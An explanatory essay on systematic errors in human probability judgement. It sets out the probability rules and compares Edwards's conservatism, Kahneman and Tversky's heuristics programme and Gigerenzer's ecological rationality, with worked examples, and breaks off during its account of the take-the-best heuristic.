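# Systematic errors in probability judgement: broken rules, useful shortcuts or noise

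## Probability rules and what counts as an error

Probability judgement is the everyday act of estimating how likely something is without calculating it. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the 1950s and have repeatedly found errors that most people make in the same direction. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told volunteers about a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The volunteers correctly said that a person picked at random had a 30% chance of being an engineer. For Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability and colleagues who like him, they said 50%, although nothing in the description points to either profession.

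Psychologists disagree about what such errors mean. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people use heuristics, simple procedures that draw on only part of the information, when they should use the rules of probability. Gerd Gigerenzer and others replied that the heuristics suit the world people live in, and that many of the supposed errors are not errors. A third group holds that people do follow the rules, but apply them to unreliable memories or a few imagined cases. Judging between these views requires knowing the rules and using the word "error" carefully.

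### Four rules

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something. Ward Edwards, the American psychologist who did most to found this field, gave it a practical meaning in a study for the US Air Force, *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (1966). He defined your probability for an event as the price you would pay now for a reliable promise of one dollar if the event happens. By this definition, even an event that happens only once, such as a particular title fight, can have a probability.

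Probability theory limits which probabilities can consistently be assigned to related events. If 30 of the 100 households on a street have a dog, 20 have a cat and 8 have both, a household picked at random has a 30% chance of having a dog, a 20% chance of having a cat and an 8% chance of having both. The chance that it has at least one of the two must then be 42%, because adding 30% and 20% counts the households with both twice.

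The complement rule is that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 1. If the chance of a dog is 30%, the chance of no dog is 70%.

Under the conjunction rule, "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. The 8 households with both a cat and a dog are among the 20 with a cat, so "a cat and a dog" cannot be more probable than "a cat". Although the rule seems obvious, most people who read a description of a politically minded woman called Linda break it by ranking "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller".

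The addition rule gives the probability that at least one of two things is true: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). If 30% of households have one kind of animal, 20% have another and 8% have both, then 30 + 20 − 8, or 42%, have at least one. Without the subtraction, the households with both would be counted twice.

Bayes' theorem covers the change of a probability in the light of evidence. If H is a hypothesis and E the evidence, then

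P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

Suppose that of 100 households, 30 have a dog, 20 have a cat and 8 have both. The chance that a household has a dog is 30%. This is the base rate, meaning how common something is before any evidence about the particular case. If a cat appears in the window, the chance rises to 40%, because 8 of the 20 cat households have a dog. We can also calculate this by multiplying the base rate by the share of dog households that have a cat, then dividing by the share of all households that have a cat. This gives 0.30 × (8/30) / 0.20 = 0.40.

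The theorem is often easier to use with odds. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For Dick, the odds start at 30 to 70. His description fits an engineer and a lawyer equally well, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

### Two bags of poker chips

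Edwards wanted to know whether people revise their opinions as Bayes' theorem prescribes. His best-known problem has two bookbags, one with 700 red chips and 300 blue, the other with 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag by flipping a fair coin, then draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. The task is to judge how probable it is that this is the mostly red bag.

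The odds that the chips came from the mostly red bag start at 1 to 1. A red chip is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely to come from that bag, so each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, leaving four red chips that raise the odds to (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6 to 1. This is a probability of about 0.97.

Most people say about 0.7, which would be correct after seeing a single red chip and nothing else. A second red chip should raise the probability to 0.84, a third to 0.93 and a fourth to 0.97.

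Edwards called this shortfall conservatism, and it appeared across repeated estimates. In the standard version of the experiment, as Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) describe it in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, people gave a new estimate after every chip, learned at the end of each sequence which bag it had come from, and began again with other bags, until they had made hundreds of estimates. Phillips and Edwards (1966) reported three experiments of this kind in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*. The shortfall was the same whatever the starting probabilities and held steady as the chips accumulated, but it shrank when each chip carried less information.

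Edwards summed up the research in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968). People's opinions change in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' theorem prescribes, but by too little. They need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should. The answer of 0.7 above fits this, since four chips changed opinion only as much as one should have. Edwards thought that people understand what each chip means on its own, and that most of the error comes from combining the chips.

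Edwards's Air Force study has some good evidence for this. Volunteers read invented intelligence reports and assessed whether they pointed to war or peace. One group judged only how much more likely each report would be under one hypothesis than another, and a computer combined these judgements using Bayes' theorem. Another group kept the running odds themselves. When the computer's odds for war reached 99 to 1, the second group's were about 4 to 1. The right odds for an invented crisis are unknown, so this gap alone does not show which group was closer. But the same report includes a smaller experiment by Edwards's student Lawrence Phillips in which the right odds were known. The combined judgements were roughly correct, and the odds people estimated directly were much less accurate.

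### Coherence, accuracy and two kinds of error

Edwards could call 0.7 wrong for two separate reasons. First, it doesn't fit with the person's own beliefs, since they have accepted that the coin is fair and what each bag contains. This is a failure of coherence, the agreement of a person's probabilities with one another under the rules. Second, 0.7 fails on accuracy, the agreement of a person's probabilities with what happens in the world. If the experimenter repeated the game thousands of times and kept only the draws with 8 red and 4 blue, the bag would be the mostly red one in about 97% of them.

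In experiments with chips in bags, the standards of coherence and accuracy agree, because the experimenter has set up the situation and told people everything about it. Elsewhere they can differ. Suppose it rains on 5% of days in a desert town. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of dry weather every morning is perfectly coherent and nearly useless. A colleague who announces 4% and 95% breaks the complement rule, since the figures add up to 99%, but is a far better guide to whether to take an umbrella. Incoherent figures cannot all be accurate, because the actual frequencies of rain and dry weather add up to 100%. But the inconsistency can be too small to matter, and correcting it does not guarantee a good forecast.

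Researchers disagree about, among other things, which standard should take priority. Kahneman and Tversky generally judged people against the rules of probability. Looking back on the dispute in *The rationality wars* (2024), Gigerenzer judges rationality by how well a person functions in the world and gives internal consistency no special authority.

Averaging reduces random error but not bias. If a bathroom scale reads a kilogram high on some days and a kilogram low on others, the average of many weighings will be about right, but if it always reads a kilogram high, the average will be a kilogram high too. An error that survives averaging does not necessarily come from a faulty procedure, although it does with the second scale.

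Random memory errors can push probability estimates in a consistent direction even when the method of estimating is correct, as the computer scientist Fintan Costello and the physicist Paul Watts explain in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012). Suppose someone estimates the chance of rain by counting rainy days among 100 remembered ones, and misremembers one day in ten at random. If 5 of the days were rainy, this person will on average miss half a rainy day and wrongly count 9.5 of the 95 dry ones. The average estimate is therefore 14%, nearly three times the true figure, and repeating the estimate doesn't correct it. The errors push the estimate up because there are many more dry days than rainy ones to misremember. For an event that almost always happens, the same errors push the estimate down.

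### The intuitive statistician

Before 1970, the prevailing view of human judgement was fairly favourable. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach published a review called "Man as an Intuitive Statistician", a phrase that goes back to Egon Brunswik. Lejarraga and Hertwig counted 110 articles and more than 160 experiments in the review. In these experiments, people estimated averages, judged how spread out a set of numbers was, spotted correlations and revised their opinions about bags of chips. Peterson and Beach wrote that people live with unreliable information and that "man gambles well". They concluded that probability theory and statistics could serve as the basis for psychological models of how people draw inferences.

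They knew about conservatism but were not much troubled by it, because people's answers moved in the right direction and depended on the right things. Edwards had made much the same point in 1961, describing the college students in his field's experiments as fairly good statisticians who erred in how much they responded.

Tversky, who had worked in Edwards's laboratory, presented this research at a seminar Kahneman ran in Jerusalem. Kahneman did not believe it. He later said, "I knew I was a lousy intuitive statistician," and he saw no reason to think he was stupider than other people.

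Kahneman and Tversky answered Edwards in *Subjective Probability* (1972) with an argument about the order of people's answers. Someone who applies Bayes' theorem but adjusts too little will give answers too close to 0.5, but should still give a higher answer for stronger evidence than for weaker evidence. With two mirror-image bags or decks, the strength of the evidence depends only on the difference between the two counts. Five reds and one blue are exactly as strong evidence as 18 reds and 14 blues, since both samples have four more reds than blues. Kahneman and Tversky gave ten such problems, with cards marked X or O, to ten groups of people, who read a description of the whole sample and answered once.

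People's answers followed the proportion of Xs in the sample. The typical answer was 0.7 for 8 Xs and 4 Os and 0.6 for 18 Xs and 14 Os, though the difference between Xs and Os is four in each case. The make-up of the decks did not affect the answers. People also found a sample of 5 to 1 much more convincing than one of 40 to 20. If two-thirds of the cards in one deck are Xs and two-thirds of those in the other are Os, the correct odds are 16 to 1 for the smaller sample and more than a million to 1 for the larger. Excessive caution cannot explain why people ranked the weaker evidence above the stronger, and the paper's conclusion was that man "is not Bayesian at all".

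I think that verdict goes somewhat further than the data.

Kahneman and Tversky themselves noted that when people see the chips one at a time, as in most of Edwards's experiments, both the proportion and the difference between the counts affect their estimates. They attributed this to a habit of shifting the estimate by a fixed amount after each chip. They may be right, but the case against Edwards is strongest where people get all the evidence at once.

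A year later, in their paper on the engineers and lawyers problem, Kahneman and Tversky made the claim general. They wrote that people "do not appear to follow the calculus of chance" and instead rely on a few heuristics, which sometimes give sensible answers and sometimes lead to "severe and systematic errors".

That passage already contains both parts of the later dispute, which concern how people think and how good their judgements are. It flatly denies that people are intuitive statisticians, but its view of the results is mixed. According to the same paper, the outcome that best fits a description is often the likelier one. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman's famous survey of their work, goes further and calls the heuristics "highly economical and usually effective". But Lejarraga and Hertwig point out that neither man nor their close collaborators ran experiments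 on when the heuristics do well. Their famous findings were about when the heuristics fail.

### Three questions

Much of the argument since then has run together three questions that the two bags of chips are enough to separate.

The size of people's errors is weak evidence of whether they use probability rules, because that is a question about process. Kahneman and Tversky argued in 1972 that the value of a Bayesian model of the mind depends on whether it captures the factors that drive judgement, however accurate people's answers are. A single answer of 0.7 to Edwards's problem is not enough to identify the process behind it. Someone who applied Bayes' rule but revised too cautiously might give that answer, and so might someone who noticed that two-thirds of the chips were red and rounded up. Distinguishing the two requires a pattern of answers across many problems.

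In the bags problem, the answer 0.7 is wrong by either standard. Before calling an answer about a person or a one-off event wrong, we have to say which standard applies and what the respondent took the question to mean.

Whether the procedures work depends on the task. If the task is only to name the bag, the rule "more red than blue, so it's the red one" picks the same bag as Bayes' theorem after every possible draw, so it is right just as often. The probability itself matters if someone offers, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the bag is the mostly red one. After 8 reds and 4 blues the ticket is worth 97 cents, but a person who believes the probability is 0.7 would value it at 70 cents and turn it down.

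## The view that people use heuristics instead of probability

From 1972 on, Kahneman and Tversky designed problems whose combined answers could show how people estimate probabilities. They concluded that people asked for a probability usually answer an easier question instead, often without noticing. The mistakes people make show which question they answered.

### How errors reveal a procedure

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave a full account of how people come to use heuristics instead of probability. People make some judgements whether or not anyone asks them to. Someone who hears that Woody Allen's aunt hoped he would become a dentist immediately compares him with the usual picture of a dentist and finds the mismatch funny. People notice just as effortlessly how readily examples of something come to mind and whether one event might have caused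 another. If they then have to say how probable something is, they use one of these impressions because they already have it and would still have to work out a probability.

In this account, a heuristic is any strategy, deliberate or not, that turns such an impression into an estimate. The impression can also affect the estimate without any strategy, either by pulling the estimate towards itself or because people don't notice that they answered a different question from the one they heard.

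Researchers can't directly observe people replacing a hard question about probability with an easier one about resemblance, so the evidence has to be indirect. Correct answers provide little evidence, because the two questions usually have the same answer. For example, a man who resembles an engineer is often more likely than most to be one. Experimenters therefore look for cases in which resemblance and probability favour different answers, and check which answer people give.

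Vision researchers use illusions in the same way. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) gave the example of a mountain that looks closer on a clear day than on a hazy one. The mountain has not moved, so the haze must affect how people judge distance. Haze is usually a good clue, because distant things do look hazier, so correct judgements would never have shown that people rely on it.

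In the comparison with sight, the process that makes the mountain look too close on a clear day also gets its distance right on an ordinary day. Tversky and Kahneman thought judgement worked the same way. They rejected the idea that people hold coherent probabilities which some disturbance then distorts, and suspected that incoherence is "more than skin deep".

Judgements of probability are harder to check than judgements of distance, because a surveyor can measure the distance to a mountain but nobody can measure the probability that a particular patient will recover. Tversky and Kahneman therefore used two kinds of problem. In some, arithmetic or a count gives the right answer. In others, no one knows the right answer, so they tested whether people's judgements were coherent.

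### Judging by resemblance

Representativeness means judging a probability by how closely a case resembles a category. Kahneman and Tversky reported the most direct test of it in 1973, using a description of a graduate student called Tom W. It said he was intelligent, orderly and rather uncreative, liked neat systems and corny puns, and had little feeling for other people. One group of 65 people ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. A second group of 69, who never saw the description, estimated what percentage of all graduate students were in each field. A third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them.

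The likelihood ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the similarity ranking, where 1 is complete agreement, and −0.65 with the base rates. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in the humanities or education, although the second group had estimated that the humanities and education had about three times as many students.

A very reliable description could justify that answer. But the psychology students knew that Tom's came from projective tests, in which a psychologist interprets responses to ambiguous material, and that he had taken them in high school. They typically estimated that such tests would let someone name the right field 23% of the time. By their own estimate, they should have relied heavily on the base rates.

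A second study tested whether people rely more on base rates when they know that a description is a poor guide. Kahneman and Tversky gave volunteers sketches of five boys, telling some that predictions from such sketches were right 55% of the time and others that they were right 27% of the time. The likelihood rankings again followed similarity, with correlations of at least 0.88, and had no consistent relation to the base rates. Volunteers who heard the lower figure were less confident, but their rankings were no closer to the base rates. For a sixth student, about whom they knew nothing, people ranked the fields largely by size. So they knew the base rates and could use them, but set them aside when they had a description.

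The engineers and lawyers experiment, from the same paper, puts a number on this. Besides the 85 people who heard that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, there were 86 who heard the reverse, 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions and gave the probability that each man was an engineer, with a bonus for coming close to a panel of experts. No one knows how strongly a description such as "spends his free time on carpentry and mathematical puzzles" points to an engineer, but the design makes that unnecessary. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the odds in the two groups should differ by a factor of

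(70/30) / (30/70) = 5.44

whatever the description, because its likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels out. If the first group puts a man at 50%, the second should put him at about 84%.

The average estimates were 50% and 55%. Without any description, the second group correctly said 70%, just as the first had said 30%.

This is base-rate neglect, the habit of giving the base rate too little weight when there is evidence about the particular case. "Neglect" is slightly too strong, since the five-point gap was larger than chance would explain. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1973 that people "largely ignored" the base rates. In 1996, after others had found ways of presenting the problem that made people use base rates more, Kahneman and Tversky described them as "generally underweighted but not ignored", which also fits the original data better.

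People can also judge samples by resemblance, which leads to a different mistake. A day on which 60% of the babies born are boys resembles the general population equally well whether there were 15 births or 45, so we would expect people who judge by resemblance to ignore sample size. Kahneman and Tversky tested this in 1972 with a question about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. They asked which hospital would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies born were boys.

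The correct answer is the smaller hospital. By chance, 10 or more of 15 babies will be boys on about 55 days a year, while 28 or more of 45 will be boys on about 25. Of the 50 Stanford students who answered this version, 28 said the two hospitals would record about the same number of such days, 12 chose the larger hospital and 10 the smaller. The students had been promised an extra dollar if their answer to a randomly chosen problem was right.

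A student who found the question confusing might also have said "about the same". Another experiment in the same paper avoids this weakness because nobody had to compare two samples. Separate groups, averaging about 60 people, estimated how often each possible proportion of boys would occur on days with 10, 100 or 1,000 births. The groups' estimates were practically identical. People given 1,000 births expected days with over 60% boys about as often as people given 10, although with 1,000 births such days would almost never occur.

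### Judging by what comes to mind

Someone who is asked how common something is usually cannot count it. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that the person instead goes by how easily examples come to mind. They called this ease "an ecologically valid clue", since common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. But other things also make examples easy to recall, and these push the estimate away from the true figure.

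The first step was to show that people can sense how easily examples come to mind. Volunteers had seven seconds to estimate how many flowers, Russian novelists or four-legged animals they could name in two minutes. Across 16 such categories, the estimates correlated at 0.93 with the numbers people actually named.

In the paper's best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V each appear more often in first or third place in English words. All five are more common in third place. K appears there about twice as often as in first place in ordinary text, leaving out words of one or two letters, but words that begin with K are easier to think of. For most of the letters, 105 people thought first place was more common, while 47 thought third place was. The typical estimate was that each letter came first twice as often as third. Paying people for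 accuracy made no difference.

I would not rest much on this experiment alone. Most consonants appear more often at the start of a word, but Tversky and Kahneman deliberately chose five that do not. Someone who had learned this general fact about English would give the same answers without testing how easily words came to mind. The experiment also did not measure how easily they came to mind.

Another experiment in the paper does measure recall. Volunteers listened to a recording of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. In others, the men were the famous ones. People who tried to write down the names remembered on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 people heard the same lists and said whether there were more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

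Ease of recall can even make a part seem larger than the whole. In the 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the typical answer was about 13. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with N as the sixth letter, and typically answered about 5. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has N as its sixth letter, so the second estimate should have been at least as large as the first.

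### Linda the bank teller

Together the two estimates break the conjunction rule, but no single student gave both. In the Linda problem, the experimenter can show both possibilities to the same person.

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Eight statements about her present life followed this description, including "Linda is a bank teller", "Linda is active in the feminist movement" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

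In one group, 88 students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class. As expected, 85% ranked feminist highest of these three, then feminist bank teller, then bank teller. This ranking is not a mistake, since Linda does resemble a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller.

Other people ranked the statements by probability, and here the same order breaks the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman first gave some people a list with the combined statement and others a list with its two parts. The combined statement ranked higher than "bank teller". The researchers expected people to notice the problem once all three statements were on one list, but the rankings hardly changed. Across the Linda problem and a similar one about an accountant called Bill, 88% of people judged the combination more probable than its less likely part, an error now known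 as the conjunction fallacy. For the statements about Linda, the average probability and resemblance rankings had a correlation of 0.98.

Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make people obey the rule.

| Task | Respondents | Broke the conjunction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements by probability | 88 students with no statistics | 89% |
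| Rank eight statements by probability | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
| Choose the more probable of two statements | 142 students | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each of two statements from 1 to 9 | 119 students | 82% |
| Rate them, with "bank teller" changed to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 students | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 students | 56% |
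| Rate the probability of each of two statements from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Training in statistics helped only when the two statements stood out clearly. When 58 students read an argument for each answer, 65% found the one based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist more convincing than the argument that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

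When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called Linda only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule. This is good evidence that the resemblance causes the error. If people were misreading the word "and", they should have made the error here too.

They might still have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", and researchers have long disputed whether they did. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out such misreadings with problems on other subjects. They gave 103 hospital doctors cases such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung and asked which symptoms she was likely to have. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked the combination of a typical symptom and a very unusual one, such as shortness of breath and partial paralysis, as more likely than the unusual one alone. When asked afterwards how they had understood a listed symptom, 60 of 62 said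 they took it to mean that the patient had that symptom, possibly along with others.

One problem, about a die, doesn't use the words "and" or "probability". The die has four green faces and two red ones, and someone rolls it 20 times. You choose a sequence and win $25 if it appears anywhere in the 20 rolls. The choices include red-green-red-red-red and green-red-green-red-red-red. The second is the first with a green added at the front, so the first appears whenever the second does. But the second contains more green, which makes it look more typical of a mostly green die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the second.

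Other errors arose because people assumed that one thing caused another. Asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, the share fell to 29%. The belief that age leads to heart attacks seems to have made the combination look more probable, as Linda's politics did in the other example, though resemblance has little to do with this one.

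Tversky and Kahneman called an error a "fallacy" if most people who made it would agree, after an explanation, that it was a real conceptual mistake and that they should have known better. Most of the doctors did agree, and were dismayed. One student, however, accepted the conjunction rule and then said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

### Support theory

For its first twenty years the programme had heuristics but no equations to set against probability theory. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, supplied some. Their starting point is that people attach probabilities to descriptions, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the total:

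P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The support may come from a heuristic. How far Bill resembles an accountant, for example, could be the support for "Bill is an accountant".

The second assumption is that describing an event in more detail can increase its support. Brenner and Koehler compare "Joe will fly to Miami this year" with "Joe will fly to Miami this year for business or for pleasure". Spelling out the possibilities, which support theorists call unpacking, may remind people of one they had overlooked or make each more vivid. So the longer description should have at least as much support as the short one, but no more than the two reasons have in total when people consider each separately.

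Suppose a car will not start and the only possible causes are the battery, with a support of 6, and the fuel and the starter motor, with 4 each. Someone judging the battery compares it with "something else". If that phrase only partly brings the other two causes to mind, its support might be 5 instead of 8. The battery's judged probability is then 6/11, or 55%. If "something other than the fuel" and "something other than the starter" each have a support of 7, the fuel and the starter each get 4/11, or 36%. The three probabilities add up to 127%, an example of subadditivity, in which the parts add up to more than the whole.

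If people judge only the probability that it is the battery and the probability that it is something else, the answers are 6/11 and 5/11, which add up to 1. This is because each judgement divides one of the same two amounts of support by their total. Support theory thus predicts that people will obey the complement rule when there are two possibilities and break the addition rule when there are more. Tversky and Koehler found this pattern in their experiments, and also found that judgements of probability were more subadditive than judgements of frequency.

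Both students and professionals show the effect. *Auditor Probability Judgments* reports an experiment in which experienced auditors at large accounting firms judged the likelihood of events at a client company. When the experimenters split one hypothesis into four that together meant the same thing, its judged likelihood more than doubled.

In later experiments, however, people sometimes judged an event no more likely, or even less likely, when its description was unpacked to list the less likely ways it could happen. The lower judgements go against the assumption that more detail never reduces support.

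In Linda's case, adding "and is active in the feminist movement" narrows the event, so the probability should fall or stay the same, whereas adding "for business or for pleasure" leaves the event unchanged, so the probability should not move. In both cases people respond to what the words bring to mind. Tversky and Kahneman had already found something in between in 1982. Students put the chance of a flood in North America drowning more than 1,000 people in 1983 at 2.2% on average, while other students put the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that deadly at 3.1%.

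### Stereotypes as exaggerated differences

Representativeness had no equation for a long time, although the 1983 paper contains the beginnings of one. Of 105 people, 65% said it was more representative of a Hollywood actress to have divorced more than four times than to vote Democratic. In another group, 83% said that more Hollywood actresses vote Democratic than have divorced that often. Tversky and Kahneman explained that a trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in some comparison group, even if it is rare in both.

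The economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, with several colleagues, later turned this observation into a definition. A trait's representativeness for a group is

P(trait given group) / P(trait given comparison group),

which is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' theorem. In their model, traits with a high ratio come to mind first, and people give them too much weight. In one version, a person takes the true share of the group with each trait, multiplies it by the ratio raised to some power, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

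Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of actresses and 5% of other women have divorced repeatedly. The ratio of the two shares is 4 for repeated divorce and 80/95, or 0.84, for its absence. If the power is 1, the weights are 0.20 × 4 = 0.80 and 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.67. The judged probability of repeated divorce among actresses is then 0.80/1.47, or about 54%, when the true figure is 20%.

If the two groups were the same, both ratios would be 1 and the estimate would be correct. In this model, stereotypes only exaggerate true differences. This makes the model easier to test than the original idea, because a common stereotype with no truth behind it would be evidence against the model. The model also leaves out a case the original idea allowed, in which a person resembles a false picture of engineers.

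### What the programme claimed, and how testable it is

Kahneman and Tversky did not claim that people are hopeless at probability. They ended their 1972 paper by suggesting that people adopt heuristics because they work more often than luck would explain, and called for research on when heuristics work. The 1983 paper states that its problems "were constructed to elicit conjunction errors" and so cannot show how common such errors are. The 88% comes from problems designed to cause the mistake, so it does not measure how often people make it in general.

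Tversky and Kahneman thought that the mistake was a symptom of a wider problem. If people overestimate whatever seems representative, most of the resulting errors will not visibly break a rule of probability, because everyday life seldom puts "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" side by side. They therefore thought that the indirect version, in which nobody sees both, might be the more realistic guide to ordinary reasoning. But it does not measure how often that reasoning leads to errors.

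Gigerenzer raised a different objection in 1991, that representativeness and availability are "largely undefined concepts" that can explain almost any result after the fact. A researcher could say that people judged by resemblance if they neglected the base rate, and by something else if they used it.

Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that an experimenter can measure resemblance without defining it, by asking people to judge it. In the Tom W. study, they used one group's ranking by similarity to predict another group's ranking by probability. The two rankings could have differed, but they matched almost perfectly. The experiment with the famous names works the same way, because the people who tried to recall the names showed which ones came to mind more easily.

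Tversky and Kahneman also predicted which heuristic people would use in their 1973 paper on availability. Volunteers saw six rows of symbols, each with five Xs and one O, and imagined paths that ran from top to bottom through one symbol in each row. Paths with five Xs and one O are more common than paths with six Xs, by about 40% to 33%. But a path of six Xs is easier to trace, and 54 of the 73 volunteers thought those were more common. Other volunteers got the same problem as a card game, in which six players each draw a card from a deck that is five-sixths X. Five Xs and one O matches the proportions of the deck, and 71 of 82 people correctly chose it as more common. Tversky and Kahneman had expected this difference because they thought people would focus on single paths in the diagram and on the make-up of the deck in the card game.

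This answers part of Gigerenzer's objection. Someone who measures resemblance can predict the order of people's answers, and a change in presentation sometimes shows which heuristic people will use. But the theory doesn't predict how large an error will be, or how much help people need to avoid it. In the health survey, Tversky and Kahneman found that 65% of students broke the conjunction rule when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated numbers out of 100 men. They called such changes in the question "seemingly inconsequential" and explained the drop afterwards.

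## The view that the heuristics suit the world people live in

Tversky and Kahneman granted that heuristics usually work, but did not specify when. Gigerenzer and his research group took up that question in the 1990s. They argued that the same heuristic can work well in one setting and badly in another, so judging how well people reason requires studying the setting as closely as the reasoning.

### Simon's scissors

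The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, who compared the mind and its environment to the blades of a pair of scissors, because studying only one of them does not explain how people make judgements.

Where a high ball lands depends on its initial speed and angle, its spin, the wind and air resistance. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe how a baseball player can catch one without knowing any of these. Once the ball is high, the player looks at it, starts running and adjusts the running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant, which leads to the place where the ball comes down. Before then, the player instead adjusts the speed so that the image of the ball rises at a constant rate.

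Gigerenzer calls this fit between a procedure and its environment ecological rationality. The player's aim is to catch the ball, so nobody would judge the running by how closely it follows the equations of motion. Gigerenzer applies the same reasoning to judgement in general, and so puts success in the world above consistency.

Gigerenzer (2018) adds in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* that a statistical principle does not automatically set the standard for every situation. Statisticians check whether a problem meets a principle's assumptions before they apply it, and he wants psychologists to do the same before they call a departure from the principle a bias.

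In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer also argues that most of the supposed errors do not break the rules of probability. The ecological argument does not depend on this claim, because on that view people may be reasoning well even when they break the rules.

### Risk and uncertainty

Probability rules apply most clearly when someone can list everything that might happen. Leonard Savage, the statistician who set out axioms for rational choice with personal probabilities in 1954, called such a situation a small world. Roulette and Edwards's game with two bags of chips are both small worlds. Gigerenzer speaks of risk when people know the probabilities in a small world, and of ambiguity when they don't, as with a slot machine whose owner keeps its settings secret. He reserves "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can complete the list. John Maynard Keynes gave the price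 of copper twenty years ahead as one example in 1937. A mine owner can name some things that would affect it, but cannot list the inventions that might replace copper.

The probabilities in a list of outcomes must add up to 1 only if the list is complete. Gigerenzer concludes that under uncertainty, when the list is incomplete, nobody can meaningfully assign probabilities to the outcomes, even as personal beliefs. Savage thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply his own theory in such cases. The economist Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty and said we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

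Gigerenzer's conclusion is too strong as it stands. Anyone can complete a list of possibilities by adding "something else", and by Edwards's definition the mine owner has a probability as soon as he can name a price for a promise of a dollar if the price of copper doubles. But neither step helps him decide which price to name. Bayes' theorem gives good answers when its inputs are good, and here they are guesses.

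Even complete information may not be enough to find the best answer. A traveller who wants the shortest round trip through ten towns has 181,440 routes to compare, and with 61 towns the routes outnumber the estimated atoms in the universe. An answer that is correct in a small world may also be bad advice outside it. Reinhard Selten, who won a Nobel prize in economics for his work on game theory, proved that in an idealised model a chain store should respond peacefully to each new competitor. He added that if he ran a real chain store, he would respond aggressively to deter other competitors.

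### Choosing with one reason

Gigerenzer's group states each heuristic as an explicit series of steps, partly to avoid the vagueness he had criticised in representativeness. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that psychologists have used representativeness to explain both why gamblers think black is due after a run of reds and why basketball fans think a player who has just scored several times will score again.

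The group's best-known procedure is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published in 1996. It applies when someone has to decide which of two things scores higher on some measure, for example which of two cities has more people. It relies on cues, which are yes-or-no facts that tend to go with a higher score. Each cue has a validity:

validity = correct inferences using the cue / possible inferences using the cue.

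Suppose someone knows of 50 pairs of cities where only one city in each pair has a top-division football team, and the city with the team is larger in 45 of them. The validity of the football cue is then 45/50, or 0.90.

Take-the-best has three rules:

1. Search: look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop: end the search at the first cue that only one of the two cities has.
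3. Decide: infer that the city with this cue is the larger.

Here are two invented cities with invented cue values.

| Cue | Validity | Arden | Belmont |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Top-division football team | 0.90 | yes | no |
| International airport | 0.80 | no | yes |
| University | 0.75 | no | yes |

Someone using take-the-best first checks whether either city is the capital. Neither is, so they move on to football. Only Arden has a team, so they stop and answer Arden, without considering the airport or the university.

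Bayes' theorem gives a different answer if the cues are independent, meaning that once we know which city is larger, knowing one cue doesn't help us predict another. The football team gives odds of 9 to 1 for Arden (0.90/0.10). The airport gives odds of 4 to 1 for Belmont and the university 3 to 1, which multiply to 12 to 1. The combined odds are 12 to 9 for Belmont, a probability of 57%, so take-the-best has picked the city less likely to be larger.

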